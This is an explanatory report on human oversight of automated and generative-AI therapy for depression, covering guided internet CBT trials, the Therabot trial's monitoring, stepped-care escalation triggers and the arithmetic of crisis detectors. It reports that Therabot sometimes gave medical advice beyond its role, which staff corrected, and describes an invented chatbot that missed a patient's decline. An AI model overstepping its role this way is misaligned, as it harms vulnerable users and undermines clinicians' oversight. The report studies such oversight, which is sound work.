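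At the end of treatment, people with guidance scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people without it (interval 0.2 to 1.4), a small difference. Unguided courses lowered scores by 0.9 points more than usual care, so guidance roughly doubled a modest benefit. Depression scores fell by at least half in 48 per cent of people with guidance and 37 per cent of people without. The analysis found no difference between guided and unguided courses at six and 12 months after people joined the trials, although only eight trials contributed data at each point.

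Guidance helped people more if they were more depressed at the start. For people with starting PHQ-9 scores of 5 to 9, it made little or no difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Among people with moderate depression, 46 per cent responded with guidance and 39 per cent without. Among those with moderately severe depression (scores of 15 to 19), 55 per cent responded with guidance and 40 per cent without. A service with few staff could reasonably offer guidance first to people who score 10 or more.

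On average, 25 per cent of people in guided courses dropped out of the study, compared with 29 per cent in unguided courses. The gap in treatment completion was larger. In the 25 trials that reported it, people completed 76 per cent of their sessions with guidance and 54 per cent without.

Direct comparisons of guided and unguided programmes have had mixed results. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* reviews five. In one, people with guidance were less depressed than people without it at four months but not at 12. Another found no significant difference between a course guided by a psychotherapist and the same course without one. In a third, which treated anxiety, people with phone or email guidance completed more of the programme, but their anxiety did not improve more than that of people without guidance.

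A larger trial, *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students* (Koelen, Klein and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 801 Dutch students with raised anxiety or depression to a course with human guidance, the same course with computer guidance, or usual care. Koelen, Klein and colleagues concluded that the course worked and found no reason to prefer human guidance. Students at one university are a narrow group, and the finding may not apply to sicker patients, for whom Karyotaki and colleagues found guidance most useful.

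### How much time the human support took

Karyotaki and colleagues grouped courses by whether they included guidance, not by how long the guidance lasted, so their analysis can't show how many minutes of it produced the 0.8-point benefit. Individual trials give some idea of the range.

In Pittsburgh, care managers contacted patients every two weeks for about two months and then monthly until the sixth month. Rollman and colleagues report that the fortnightly contacts took about 15 to 30 minutes each. The median patient who had the course alone received four phone calls and nine emails. At that length, the calls would total one to two hours over six months. If each email took as long as a call, the calls and emails together would total between three and six and a half hours. Specialists had less time for each patient. If the team had divided its weekly hour of case review equally among a full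 caseload of 90 to 100 patients, each would have had less than 45 seconds a week.

Gega, Swift and colleagues (2012), in *Computerised therapy for depression with clinician vs. assistant*, planned a trial in which patients would have 12 weekly support calls, either brief or extended, with either a clinician or an assistant. The brief calls would last five to ten minutes each, or one to two hours in total per patient. Unlike comparisons of guided and unguided courses, this design could show whether longer calls or more expert callers are worth their cost.

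### Encouragement, correction and rescue

Of the kinds of human support for automated therapy, encouragement has the best evidence. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites an earlier review in which 72 per cent of people completed internet CBT when a therapist guided them, 65 per cent when staff gave only practical support, and 26 per cent when they had no support. These percentages come from different trials, but they suggest that someone without clinical skills can help most people complete treatment. Karyotaki and colleagues likewise found no strong evidence that results depended on whether the guide was a layperson, a psychology student or a licensed therapist.

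Even with a care manager encouraging them, 14 per cent of patients in Pittsburgh never logged in to the course. Rotondi and colleagues report that the figure was 24 per cent among African American patients and 12 per cent among white patients. People in worse physical health and people with less education were also less likely to start. Few patients who had not started within three months ever did, so a supervisor who waits for a poor depression score before intervening would miss them.

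The result from Koelen and colleagues suggests that developers may be able to automate some of this encouragement. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), a trial from the company Limbic, tested a generative system for this purpose. If software can take over the reminders, the case for human involvement will depend more on correction and rescue.

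Clinical correction is much harder to find in the trial results. The Pittsburgh team could recommend drugs and referrals, but its patients did not clearly receive more of either. At six months, 65 per cent of patients given the course alone were taking an antidepressant, against 54 per cent in usual care, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of this size. About 17 and 18 per cent, respectively, had seen a mental health specialist. The records do not show whether doctors changed doses, so the results may miss some correction.

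Either correction or encouragement could explain why guidance has a larger benefit in severe depression. Sicker patients are more likely to need a change of treatment, but they may also find it harder to finish a course alone.

The trials do not measure whether human support rescues patients in crisis. Rollman and colleagues excluded actively suicidal patients, and staff also advised a patient's doctor if an assessor found that someone in usual care was suicidal or had symptoms that had worsened by 25 per cent. This was right, but it meant that the trial could not show what happens without such protection. A 2025 pilot with 57 American veterans, described in *Adapting depression collaborative care models to increase uptake*, also combined computerised CBT with a care manager and excluded actively suicidal people.

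Serious deterioration is also too uncommon for most trials to detect. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* combined 19 studies of guided courses in ordinary services and found that an average of 2.9 per cent of patients got worse, or about nine people in a group of 300. The studies had no randomised comparison groups, so they do not show whether guidance kept the rate low.

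### Therabot and the staff behind it

The Pittsburgh care managers monitored their patients and mostly didn't need to check the software, because it delivered a fixed course of prepared lessons. A generative chatbot composes a new reply each time, so its supervisors have to watch for replies that could cause harm as well as for patients in trouble. The older trials provide no evidence about monitoring replies.

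Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, was the first generative system for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through social media advertisements for the trial, published in 2025 as *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to chat, and they kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

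National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that after four weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The difference was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight weeks. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks.

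These are large effects, but a waiting list is an easy comparison. The psychologist Robert Levenson, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that trials of this kind almost always find that "something is better than nothing". In the analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, guided courses beat waiting lists by 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and unguided ones by 2.5. Therabot's 3.5 is close to the result for these older guided courses, although the participants were different. Around 27 per cent of Therabot trial participants were also receiving other treatment, and all participants knew which group they were in.

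Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, a senior member of the team, personally monitored all messages. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times, for example when it had given medical advice.

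About 95 per cent of those offered Therabot used it, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. If the chatbot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. A clinician who read a few dozen replies a week could easily go months without seeing one that needed correcting.

This was human-on-the-loop oversight, but with unusually full coverage. Staff did not approve replies in advance, so a participant could act on bad advice before anyone made contact. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use rose at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A supervisor who works office hours would not read overnight conversations until the next morning.

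Reviewing every conversation also takes time. Heinz and colleagues report that participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours. Even if staff read ten times as fast as participants chatted, they would have needed about 37 minutes per participant to review everything. The Pittsburgh care managers spent longer than that on phone calls, but their treatment lasted six months, while Therabot's lasted weeks.

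### Later results for generative AI

Evidence published in late 2026 is less encouraging. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 participants, though results varied considerably between studies. Across eight studies of anxiety, chatbots had almost no effect (0.03, with an interval that includes zero). Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reports on another review, which found a modest benefit for depression from generative AI, but the trials were too weak to establish that the technology was responsible.

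In a recent study, a generative chatbot did not reduce symptoms of anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, calls it a health chatbot, so it may have been less specialised than Therabot. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that four or eight weeks of improvement in one trial will carry over to other systems and users.

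Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. ChatGPT is a stronger comparison than a waiting list, and including it lets the trial test whether a purpose-built chatbot is better than a general one. Because no group had a supervising clinician, the trial cannot show what one would add to either chatbot.

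### Oversight that nobody randomised

None of these trials randomised the oversight of a generative AI system. In the Therabot trial, the treatment group received both the chatbot and the staff who monitored it, and the waiting-list group received neither. Koelen and colleagues did randomise human involvement, but their guides supported students through a course rather than catching a chatbot's mistakes.

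Staff interventions are unlikely to explain most of Therabot's average effect on depression. Staff intervened 28 times among 106 people, so even if each intervention involved a different person, about three quarters of the group had none. For the interventions alone to account for the 3.5-point difference, the people who received them would need to have improved by about 13 points more than everyone else, which is hard to believe. The chatbot itself, the daily prompts, and the disappointment of being put on a waiting list are more plausible contributors.

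Safety is different, because a few cases can decide the outcome. Without staff monitoring, some of the people who prompted the 15 safety interventions might have sought help anyway, and others might have come to serious harm. The trial is therefore not evidence that a similar chatbot would be safe without monitoring. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, shares Jacobson's view that generative AI is not ready to work alone in mental health, according to Digital Health Insights. Their caution is sensible, but it rests on clinical judgement and the errors the team saw, because the trial had no unmonitored group.

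The trial also doesn't show how much monitoring is enough. Staff might have caught the same problems by reading only the conversations that an automatic filter flagged, or they might have missed half of them. To find out, researchers could give every user the same emergency alerts, then randomly assign some users to have all their conversations read and others to have only flagged ones read. This trial would have to be much larger than Therabot's, because splitting the Dartmouth team's 106 users this way would have left only six or seven replies that needed correcting in each half. Deaths and suicide attempts are too rare to compare, so it would be more practical for independent clinicians to read conversations from both groups afterwards, without knowing which group each came from, and count the harmful replies and missed warnings.

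## When a case should be passed to a human

Few services can have staff read every reply, as the Therabot team did. Most need escalation triggers, which are rules or signals for passing a case from the front-line worker or AI to someone with more authority or skill. Collaborative and stepped care have relied on such rules for decades. Many of the rules identify patients who have not improved or have stopped attending, rather than emergencies.

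### What sets off an escalation

Immediate danger is the most obvious reason to pass a case to a human. It can show up in something a person says or in their answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question, where the most cautious threshold is any answer above zero. That threshold flags people who have passing thoughts of death but are in no immediate danger. It also misses some people who are in danger, because patients answer the question only when a questionnaire is due.

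Worsening scores are a slower signal. *Statistical design and analysis in trials of proportionate interventions* (Candlish, Teare and colleagues, 2019) tabulates the decision rules of 37 stepped care studies. One programme, for people with HIV and depression, counted a rise of 5 or more PHQ-9 points as a failure to respond. However, *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) treats only a change of 6 points or more as statistically reliable, so a 5-point rise could be noise. The rule also can't flag worsening in the sickest patients, because the scale ends at 27 and a patient who starts at 24, for example, can't go up by 5.

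Stepped care depends most on a different trigger, a lack of improvement by a set date. IMPACT reconsidered treatment after 8 to 12 weeks, and the HIV programme also escalated patients whose score had fallen by less than half. Setting the date too early gives people who were about to recover treatment they didn't need, while setting it too late leaves patients for months on something that isn't working. The rule also requires a score on that date, which patients may decline to give when they are at a low point, as Mina did.

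Services can easily count missed contacts, but it is hard to know what they mean, because a patient who doesn't answer may be worse, better or just away. Interpreting silence is even harder with a chatbot, because most users have no appointment to miss. The service therefore has to decide in advance how long a user can be silent before someone looks into it.

A patient may also need something outside the front-line worker's role, in which case the threshold is a category of problem rather than a number. The English services in the trial by Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues did not accept people with psychosis, bipolar disorder, substance dependence or acute suicidal risk. Staff decided this at the first assessment, so someone had to notice if one of these problems emerged later. An AI system may not identify the limits of its role, as when Therabot gave medical advice that staff had to correct.

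The last trigger is a request for a person, and one clear request should be enough. *Stepping Up* (Nicholas, Ringland and colleagues, 2019) followed 151 depressed adults who began an online therapy course with a weekly coaching call and could move to telephone therapy if they did not improve. Before treatment, 50 of them said they would prefer telephone therapy. Of these, 36 per cent later met the criteria for moving to it, compared with 18 per cent of the others, although the 50 had been no more depressed at the start. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and it doesn't show that giving people their choice at the outset would have helped them more. But it suggests that a service should record the preference and monitor those users more closely. This trigger can miss people who have lost hope or grown attached to the chatbot, because they may never ask.

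### Rules for moving up a step

Stepped care trials have no standard rule for when to move a patient up a step. *Stepped care treatment delivery for depression*, by van Straten, Hill and colleagues, reviewed 14 randomised trials. Five moved patients up if their score was still above a fixed cut-off, five based the decision on how far the score had fallen, and three combined the two methods. In a trial in Goa, lay counsellors judged improvement after giving a questionnaire, using a rule the trial did not specify.

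A cut-off and an improvement rule can lead to different decisions about the same patient. Suppose a service moves patients to more intensive care unless they score below 10 on the PHQ-9. A patient who goes from 24 to 12 moves up even though her score has halved, while a patient who goes from 11 to 9 stays where he is even though his score has hardly changed. If the service instead requires scores to fall by half, the first patient stays and the second moves up.

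The trial Nicholas and colleagues analysed had a more elaborate rule. Between weeks 4 and 8, patients moved up if they scored above 16 on the PHQ-9 for two weeks running. The threshold dropped to 12 for weeks 9 to 13 and to 8 after that, and nobody moved after week 16. The thresholds reflect the improvement patients should be making, and requiring two high scores keeps one bad week from moving a patient up.

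This caution causes delay. The median participant started with a score of 16, and someone whose score stayed at exactly 16 would not have met the rule until week 10. Of the 151 participants, 36 met it, half of them before the tenth week, and all 36 agreed to move. Nicholas and colleagues reasonably take the low number as support for the online course, but thresholds this high in the early weeks also keep some people on the first step even though they are not improving.

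In ordinary services, few patients may move up to more intensive treatment. In the stepped care arm of the English trial, 289 patients began with a low-intensity treatment such as guided self-help, and only 28 of them, about one in ten, went on to a more intensive therapy. Yet fewer than half of the depressed patients in that arm reached the trial's target for improvement. About 31 per cent of patients in the arm dropped out of treatment, some of them probably before anyone could offer the next step.

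### What the stepped care trials found

Van Straten and colleagues were able to combine ten of the trials they reviewed, with 4,580 patients. Six months after the start, stepped care had reduced depression by 0.34 standard deviations compared with usual care (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.48). Usual care was a weak comparison, because researchers had found the patients by screening and often did not tell the family doctor about those in the control group. Van Straten and colleagues think it was probably closer to no care.

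In eight of the ten trials in the review, the steps did not become more intensive. Patients switched or combined treatments, as in IMPACT, and the average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations. In the two trials with steps of rising intensity, the average benefit was only 0.07. Van Straten and colleagues advise against treating this gap as evidence against starting everyone on the lightest treatment, because one trial with a very large effect, in Santiago, accounted for it. They also point to two prevention trials in which programmes with rising steps roughly halved new cases of depression or anxiety.

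The prevention results now look less secure. *Effectiveness of stepped care for mental health disorders*, by Jeitani, Fahey and colleagues, cites a later analysis of three prevention trials that found an odds ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.38. That range is compatible with a large benefit or with some harm.

Jeitani and colleagues found more positive results for treatment. They pooled trials from ten earlier reviews and found that patients in stepped care were 1.52 times as likely as those in usual care to respond within three to six months (interval 1.30 to 1.78). If 30 of every 100 patients responded in usual care, about 46 would respond in stepped care. However, results varied widely between trials, and many of the trials also tested collaborative care, so the evidence for the two approaches partly overlaps. Results outside primary care are mixed too. *Stepped-care models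 for cancer symptom management* reports that 5 of 11 studies of distress in cancer patients favoured stepped care.

A harder test is whether stepped care does as well as giving everyone intensive therapy. Hill, Kuyken and Richards wrote in *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)* (2014) that no trial had examined this. In the later trial that Nicholas and colleagues analysed, patients who began online and moved up if necessary did no worse than patients who had telephone therapy from the start, but their care cost about as much.

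None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the decision to escalate. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients who meet the trigger either to move up or to stay. Candlish and colleagues found a trial with a similar design for whiplash injuries. Patients who still had symptoms after three weeks were randomised a second time, to either one session of advice from a physiotherapist or up to six sessions of physiotherapy. An AI service could test its own triggers in the same way, except those for immediate danger.

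### Sending some patients straight to intensive treatment

A service might avoid waiting for the first treatment to fail if it could predict which patients will need more. Delgadillo and colleagues tested this in the StratCare trial at four services in northern England. They randomised 30 clinicians, who assessed 951 patients by phone. Half the clinicians used ordinary stepped care guidelines, and the others received a recommendation from a machine learning program.

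The program estimated each patient's chance of full remission from measures of depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality, together with employment status and ethnicity. It classed patients with a poor outlook as complex and recommended immediate intensive therapy. It recommended that most others start with a low-intensity treatment, unless they had a condition such as post-traumatic stress disorder for which guidelines already called for full therapy. The clinician and patient discussed the recommendation before deciding on a treatment, and their choice matched it in about 90 per cent of cases.

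Among patients who were depressed at the start, 52.3 per cent improved in the stratified group and 45.1 per cent in the stepped group, an odds ratio of 1.40 (interval 1.04 to 1.87). Improvement meant finishing with a PHQ-9 score below 10 and at least 6 points lower than at the start. Stratified care cost £104.50 more per patient than stepped care.

The clearer benefit of stratified care was among the standard cases, not the complex cases where the theory had predicted it. Among standard cases, 58.3 per cent improved with stratified care and 48.3 per cent with stepped care. Among the 225 complex cases, the figures were 39.4 and 33.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of that size. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra therapy, rather than the matching, may explain the result, since 57 per cent of the stratified group had intensive treatment, compared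 with 29 per cent of the stepped group. The allocation figures fit that explanation, as at least 126 of the 286 patients in the stratified group who went straight to intensive therapy were not complex cases.

StratCare is good evidence that a program can advise on the first treatment without worsening results, at least when a clinician makes the decision with the patient. It is weaker evidence that a program can identify the people who most need a human, partly because the services had turned away anyone at acute risk of suicide before the program received any data.

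### Patients who are not on track

Feedback systems also make predictions, but they revise them as treatment goes on. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the more advanced ones work. The patient fills in a questionnaire regularly, often at every session. Software compares the score with a curve, based on earlier patients' records, that shows the range of scores expected at each point in treatment. If the score is much worse than expected, the software alerts the therapist that the patient is "not on track".

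Suppose a patient starts at 20 and scores 19 at the sixth session, by which time most similar patients have fallen to between 8 and 17. The curve flags her because she has improved less than expected. A rule based on rising scores would miss her, and her formal review may still be a long way off.

Therapists need help predicting which patients will deteriorate. De Jong and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians made this prediction for their 550 patients. They named three, but 40 had deteriorated by the end of therapy.

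The average effect of feedback is nonetheless small. In the largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues cite, covering 58 studies, feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.17 among patients not on track. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites a larger early effect, averaging 0.39 in the first three studies but 0.10 in a later set of twelve.

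Effects were larger, between 0.35 and 0.49, when not-on-track alerts came with support tools. These might be extra questionnaires about motivation or the relationship with the therapist, or instructions for dealing with common obstacles. This mostly compares different studies, so the tools may not explain all of the difference, but it makes sense that a warning is more useful when the therapist knows how to respond.

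*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and Lucock, 2018) reports similar evidence from a large trial in eight English NHS trusts. A later cost analysis (Delgadillo, 2021) lists 77 therapists and 2,233 patients. According to de Jong and colleagues, not-on-track patients did better if their therapist received alerts. These therapists had also learned to work through obstacles with their supervisors, so the trial doesn't show that alerts alone were enough. De Jong and colleagues cite other recent work in which alerts alone brought no benefit, and note that alerts can demoralise therapists who have no instructions on how to respond. In some very ill groups, such as inpatients with personality disorders, feedback had no effect or may have done harm.

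Alerts also take up clinical time. *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice* used the number of sessions to compare how efficiently therapists treated not-on-track patients with and without feedback. Treatment was less efficient with feedback in four of six studies, perhaps because therapists kept struggling patients in treatment for longer.

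In these trials, as in the oversight of AI, software tracks the scores and a person decides what to do. But the therapist who receives an alert already knows the patient, whereas a clinician supervising a chatbot may be reading about the user for the first time. The recovery curve also may not fit people who seek out a chatbot, since they may start with milder symptoms and recover at a different pace from clinic patients. A company would need records from its own users to tell who was off track.

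### Early contact and psychiatric advice in Washington State

In *Unpacking collaborative depression care*, Bao, Druss and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when clinics do or don't act on time, using the registry of a Washington State collaborative care programme in more than 100 community clinics. They counted a patient as improved if, within six months, the PHQ-9 score fell by half or dropped below 10.

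Bao and colleagues found that patients were more likely to improve if their care manager contacted them again within four weeks of the first contact (odds ratio 1.72, interval 1.46 to 2.04). The odds are the number of patients who improved divided by the number who did not, so this ratio does not mean that 72 per cent more patients improved. Among patients who had not improved by week 8, the odds ratio for those whose case had gone to a psychiatrist within the first eight weeks was 1.11 (0.93 to 1.33), which is compatible with no benefit.

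Specialist advice may matter as well as prompt contact. The full journal article, *Unpacking Collaborative Care for Depression* (Bao, Druss and colleagues, 2016), has a different result for consultation. Patients who had one had higher odds of improving (odds ratio 1.44, 1.13 to 1.84), though there was still no sign that they improved sooner. Of the patients with a consultation, 24.9 per cent went on to improve, compared with 20.1 per cent of those without one. The article counted consultations between weeks 8 and 12, after the lack of improvement had become clear, while the earlier figure counted consultations before that point. The later window is closer to a real escalation trigger.

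These patients were not randomly assigned, and the likely biases run in both directions. Care managers tend to take their most difficult cases to the psychiatrist, which makes consultation look less useful than it is. Patients who keep an early appointment may be more motivated, which makes early contact look more useful than it is. Bao and colleagues adjusted for severity and other diagnoses, compared patients within the same clinic, and matched patients who had similar records. These methods cannot remove a difference in motivation, because the registry did not record it.

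The outcome measure could also explain part of the association between early follow-up and improvement. Patients counted as improved if they had a single good score within six months, so those whom the care manager contacted more often had more chances to record one.

The result for early contact is still worth acting on, because a phone call in the first month is cheap and unlikely to do harm. For an AI service, it suggests a time-based trigger for someone to contact any new user who has gone quiet within four weeks. Bao also warned, in Psychiatric News' *Early Follow-Up Is Key to Patient Success in Collaborative Care*, against choosing single tasks from the collaborative care model, because the tasks support one another.

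### Why most crisis alerts are false

The triggers so far mostly use scores and dates. To find people in immediate danger, an AI service would more likely use software to scan conversations. The results depend heavily on how rare crises are.

A hypothetical service handles 100,000 conversations, 500 of which involve a real crisis. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the crises, or 450, and misses the other 50. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 99,500 other conversations, which adds 1,990 false alerts. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 450 out of 2,440, or about 18 per cent.

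Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic or, particularly, with the detector. There are 199 harmless conversations for every crisis, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the crises do. The developer can make the detector stricter or looser, with results like these:

| Setting | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 70%, clears 99.8%) | 350 | 150 | 199 | 64% |
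| Middle (catches 90%, clears 98%) | 450 | 50 | 1,990 | 18% |
| Loose (catches 98%, clears 90%) | 490 | 10 | 9,950 | 5% |

Going from the strict to the middle setting finds another 100 crises, with about 18 more false alerts for each. Going from the middle to the loose setting finds only 40 more, with 199 more false alerts for each. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the chatbot only asks a gentle follow-up question, 199 unnecessary questions are justified to find one person in danger. If each alert wakes a clinician or sends the police to someone's home, the loose setting would be unworkable, and staff who see mostly false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

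A second check can remove many false alarms while missing few additional crises. Suppose a reviewer, human or software, checks all 10,440 alerts from the loose setting, confirms 95 per cent of the real crises and dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms. About 465 crises and 500 false alarms remain, so nearly half the alerts are correct, and the service still finds more crises than with the middle setting. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the detector. A second model with similar training might misclassify the same conversations.

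A detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, also depends on how common crises are among the people using the service. Among users with 50 crises per 100,000 conversations, about 2 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. In a clinic for high-risk patients with 5,000 crises per 100,000 conversations, the figure would be 70 per cent. Buyers can therefore learn very little about how a detector will work for them from its positive predictive value unless the company also reports the rate of crises used to calculate it.

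False alerts also build up for each user. If errors were independent, a person who had 50 harmless conversations with the middle setting would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alert. Repeated conversations also give the detector several chances to identify a person in crisis, but only if its errors are independent. If it can't recognise how someone expresses despair, it may miss that person every time.

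### How well AI systems detect risk

Real detectors are harder to judge than the invented one. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a policy brief for the American Medical Informatics Association, lists limited ability to detect suicidality among the chatbots' known risks. It cites a 2025 study by Pichowicz and colleagues of how mental health chatbots detect and manage suicidal thoughts.

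Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, built a system that sorts a young person's messages into green, yellow and red by how distressed the writer seems. A red message ends the conversation and brings up helplines and counselling services. Four psychologists tried an early version with an actor playing a stressed student. They were satisfied with the sorting, which usually matched their own judgement for low-stress messages. But they often rewrote the system's replies to highly stressed messages because those replies seemed vague or robotic to them.

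This is encouraging about the sorting but offers little evidence of accuracy, because Wen and colleagues collected opinions from a handful of professionals and did not count missed crises or false alarms. The system also ran on GPT-4o, which is several generations behind current models, so a newer one might do better.

Missed crises are hard to count in a live service because someone has to read the conversations that the detector cleared. In the invented example, 50 of these 97,560 conversations contain a crisis, so a clinician who read 1,000 at random would probably find one or none. Developers can instead test on scripted conversations, where they know the right answer, but an actor may express distress more plainly than a real user who is ashamed of it or undecided about asking for help.

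A single figure for "risk" would also hide differences between conditions. People with suicidal thoughts often sound distressed, but someone with a delusion may sound calm or delighted, and a system that sorts messages by distress could rate all their messages as low risk. To detect psychosis, the system would have to assess whether the user's beliefs are plausible. Gradual deterioration may not show in any single message, so testing whether a system detects it would require following simulated or real users through weeks of conversation.

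### What a crisis detector misses

Grando and Solomonides illustrate the last problem with an invented patient, Nico, who leaves hospital after a month of treatment for substance misuse. His care team recommends a chatbot because continuous outpatient support is unavailable. Over several weeks he comes to depend on it and tells it things he no longer tells his therapist or family. When he expresses hopelessness, it replies with stock encouragement. Its monitoring raises no alert, and no clinician hears of his decline until his family becomes worried.

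Nico does become suicidal, so a better crisis detector might have caught him eventually, but many other patients never reach that point. If Mina had stayed at 18 on the PHQ-9 for six months, with a zero on the ninth question each time, she would have been moderately severely depressed throughout without saying anything that a crisis detector looks for. The detector would have been right to clear each conversation on its own. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing her scores over time and asking whether she should be better by now.

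Cases like this are much more common than crises. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites figures for more than 6,000 patients in routine therapy services, of whom 56 per cent made no reliable change and another 8 per cent got worse. At that rate, if a detector as accurate as the middle setting were used to flag patients who are not improving, about 98 per cent of its alerts would be correct, so false alarms would hardly matter. The difficulty would be finding enough clinicians to respond to the correct alerts, which may be one reason for a company to prefer a detector that flags only emergencies.

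The monitoring is not hard to automate. An AI service could ask users for a PHQ-9 score every week and apply the rule Nicholas and colleagues describe, with a clinician reviewing anyone whose score stayed above the threshold for two weeks running. It would also have to treat unanswered questionnaires as a reason for review.

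## What happens after an alert

An alert helps a user only after someone reads it, decides what to do and reaches them. Collaborative care has long had a slower version of this problem, because the specialist who sees that a treatment is failing can't change it. The psychiatrist in Mina's case recommended citalopram, but the family doctor had to prescribe it and Mina had to take it.

### From the alert to the user

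Suppose a woman tells a therapy chatbot at two in the morning that she wants to kill herself, and a detector flags the message. Someone on duty has to receive the alert, with enough information to judge and act on it: what she wrote, the conversation around it, any recent questionnaire scores and a way to contact her. Contact details are easy to overlook, and a chatbot account may require only an email address, which isn't enough to send an ambulance.

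The responder can message the user, phone her, pause the AI or call the emergency services. A message is the gentlest option but may go unread. On the phone, the responder can ask direct questions and hear how she answers. Pausing the AI prevents further bad replies, but it may end the only conversation she is having, so it should rarely be the only step. The emergency services can reach her if she doesn't pick up, but she may not want them at her door.

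Staff should have a plan before an alert arrives. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide, advises health services to set up workflows in advance for suicidal thoughts, risk of violence, psychosis and other acute symptoms. Grando and Solomonides outline a graded response for people who have left hospital after a psychotic episode, starting with automated check-ins and escalating to outreach by health workers or emergency clinicians.

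The service also has to find out whether anyone reached her, which a log entry reading "notification sent" doesn't show. A useful record would show whether she answered, what she and the responder agreed on, and when someone will check on her again.

Losses at each stage add up. In a hypothetical service with 100 users in crisis, the detector flags 90 and a reviewer confirms 95 per cent of those alerts. Someone able to act opens 80 per cent of the confirmed alerts in time and reaches 70 per cent of those users. Of the people reached, 80 per cent accept help, so about 38 of the 100 are helped. A detector that flagged 98 users would raise that number to about 42, while reaching 90 per cent of users instead of 70 would raise it to about 49.

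### When the specialist can only advise

*Psychiatric Case Review and Treatment Intensification in Collaborative Care Management for Depression* (2018) measured losses of this kind in the Washington State programme, using the records of 14,960 patients from 178 clinics. After eight weeks, 9,892 patients had not improved enough and, under the programme's protocol, should have had a case review with the psychiatrist, but only 900 (9.1 per cent) had one in the next four weeks.

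After adjustment for differences between patients, 37 per cent of patients who had a review started a new depression drug between weeks 8 and 16, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not. If the reviews caused this difference, reviewing everyone else would have led about 1,500 more patients to start a new drug. If all 900 patients who had a review had started one, the increase would have been fewer than 600 patients. The programme probably missed more treatment changes because reviews did not happen than because people did not act on them.

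The registry did not record dose changes, and the study did not count changes in therapy, so some of the other 63 per cent may also have had their treatment changed. The comparison was not randomised, and care managers may have updated their medication lists for the meeting, which would make reviews look more effective. The researchers doubt that this explains much of the gap.

They also list the steps that must follow when the psychiatrist recommends a drug. The care manager tells the family doctor, who sends a prescription to the pharmacy. The patient collects the drug and starts taking it. The care manager then confirms this with the patient and records it in the registry. Many alert systems would benefit from copying the last two steps, because without them the psychiatrist would not know whether anyone had acted on the recommendation.

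Studies show that family doctors often do not follow psychiatric advice. Lieng, Aurora and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Care Physician Adherence to Telepsychiatry Recommendations*, followed up 645 recommendations for 123 patients at two clinics in a trial of remote consultations. Doctors had fully followed 47 per cent of them after six weeks and 56 per cent after six months. They had not followed about a third at all. The study leniently counted a recommendation as followed if the doctor discussed it with the patient and the patient declined it.

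At six months, doctors had fully followed 64 per cent of recommendations about medication but only 38 per cent of those about therapy, support or patient education. A family doctor can change a prescription in one appointment, but may have no therapist to refer the patient to.

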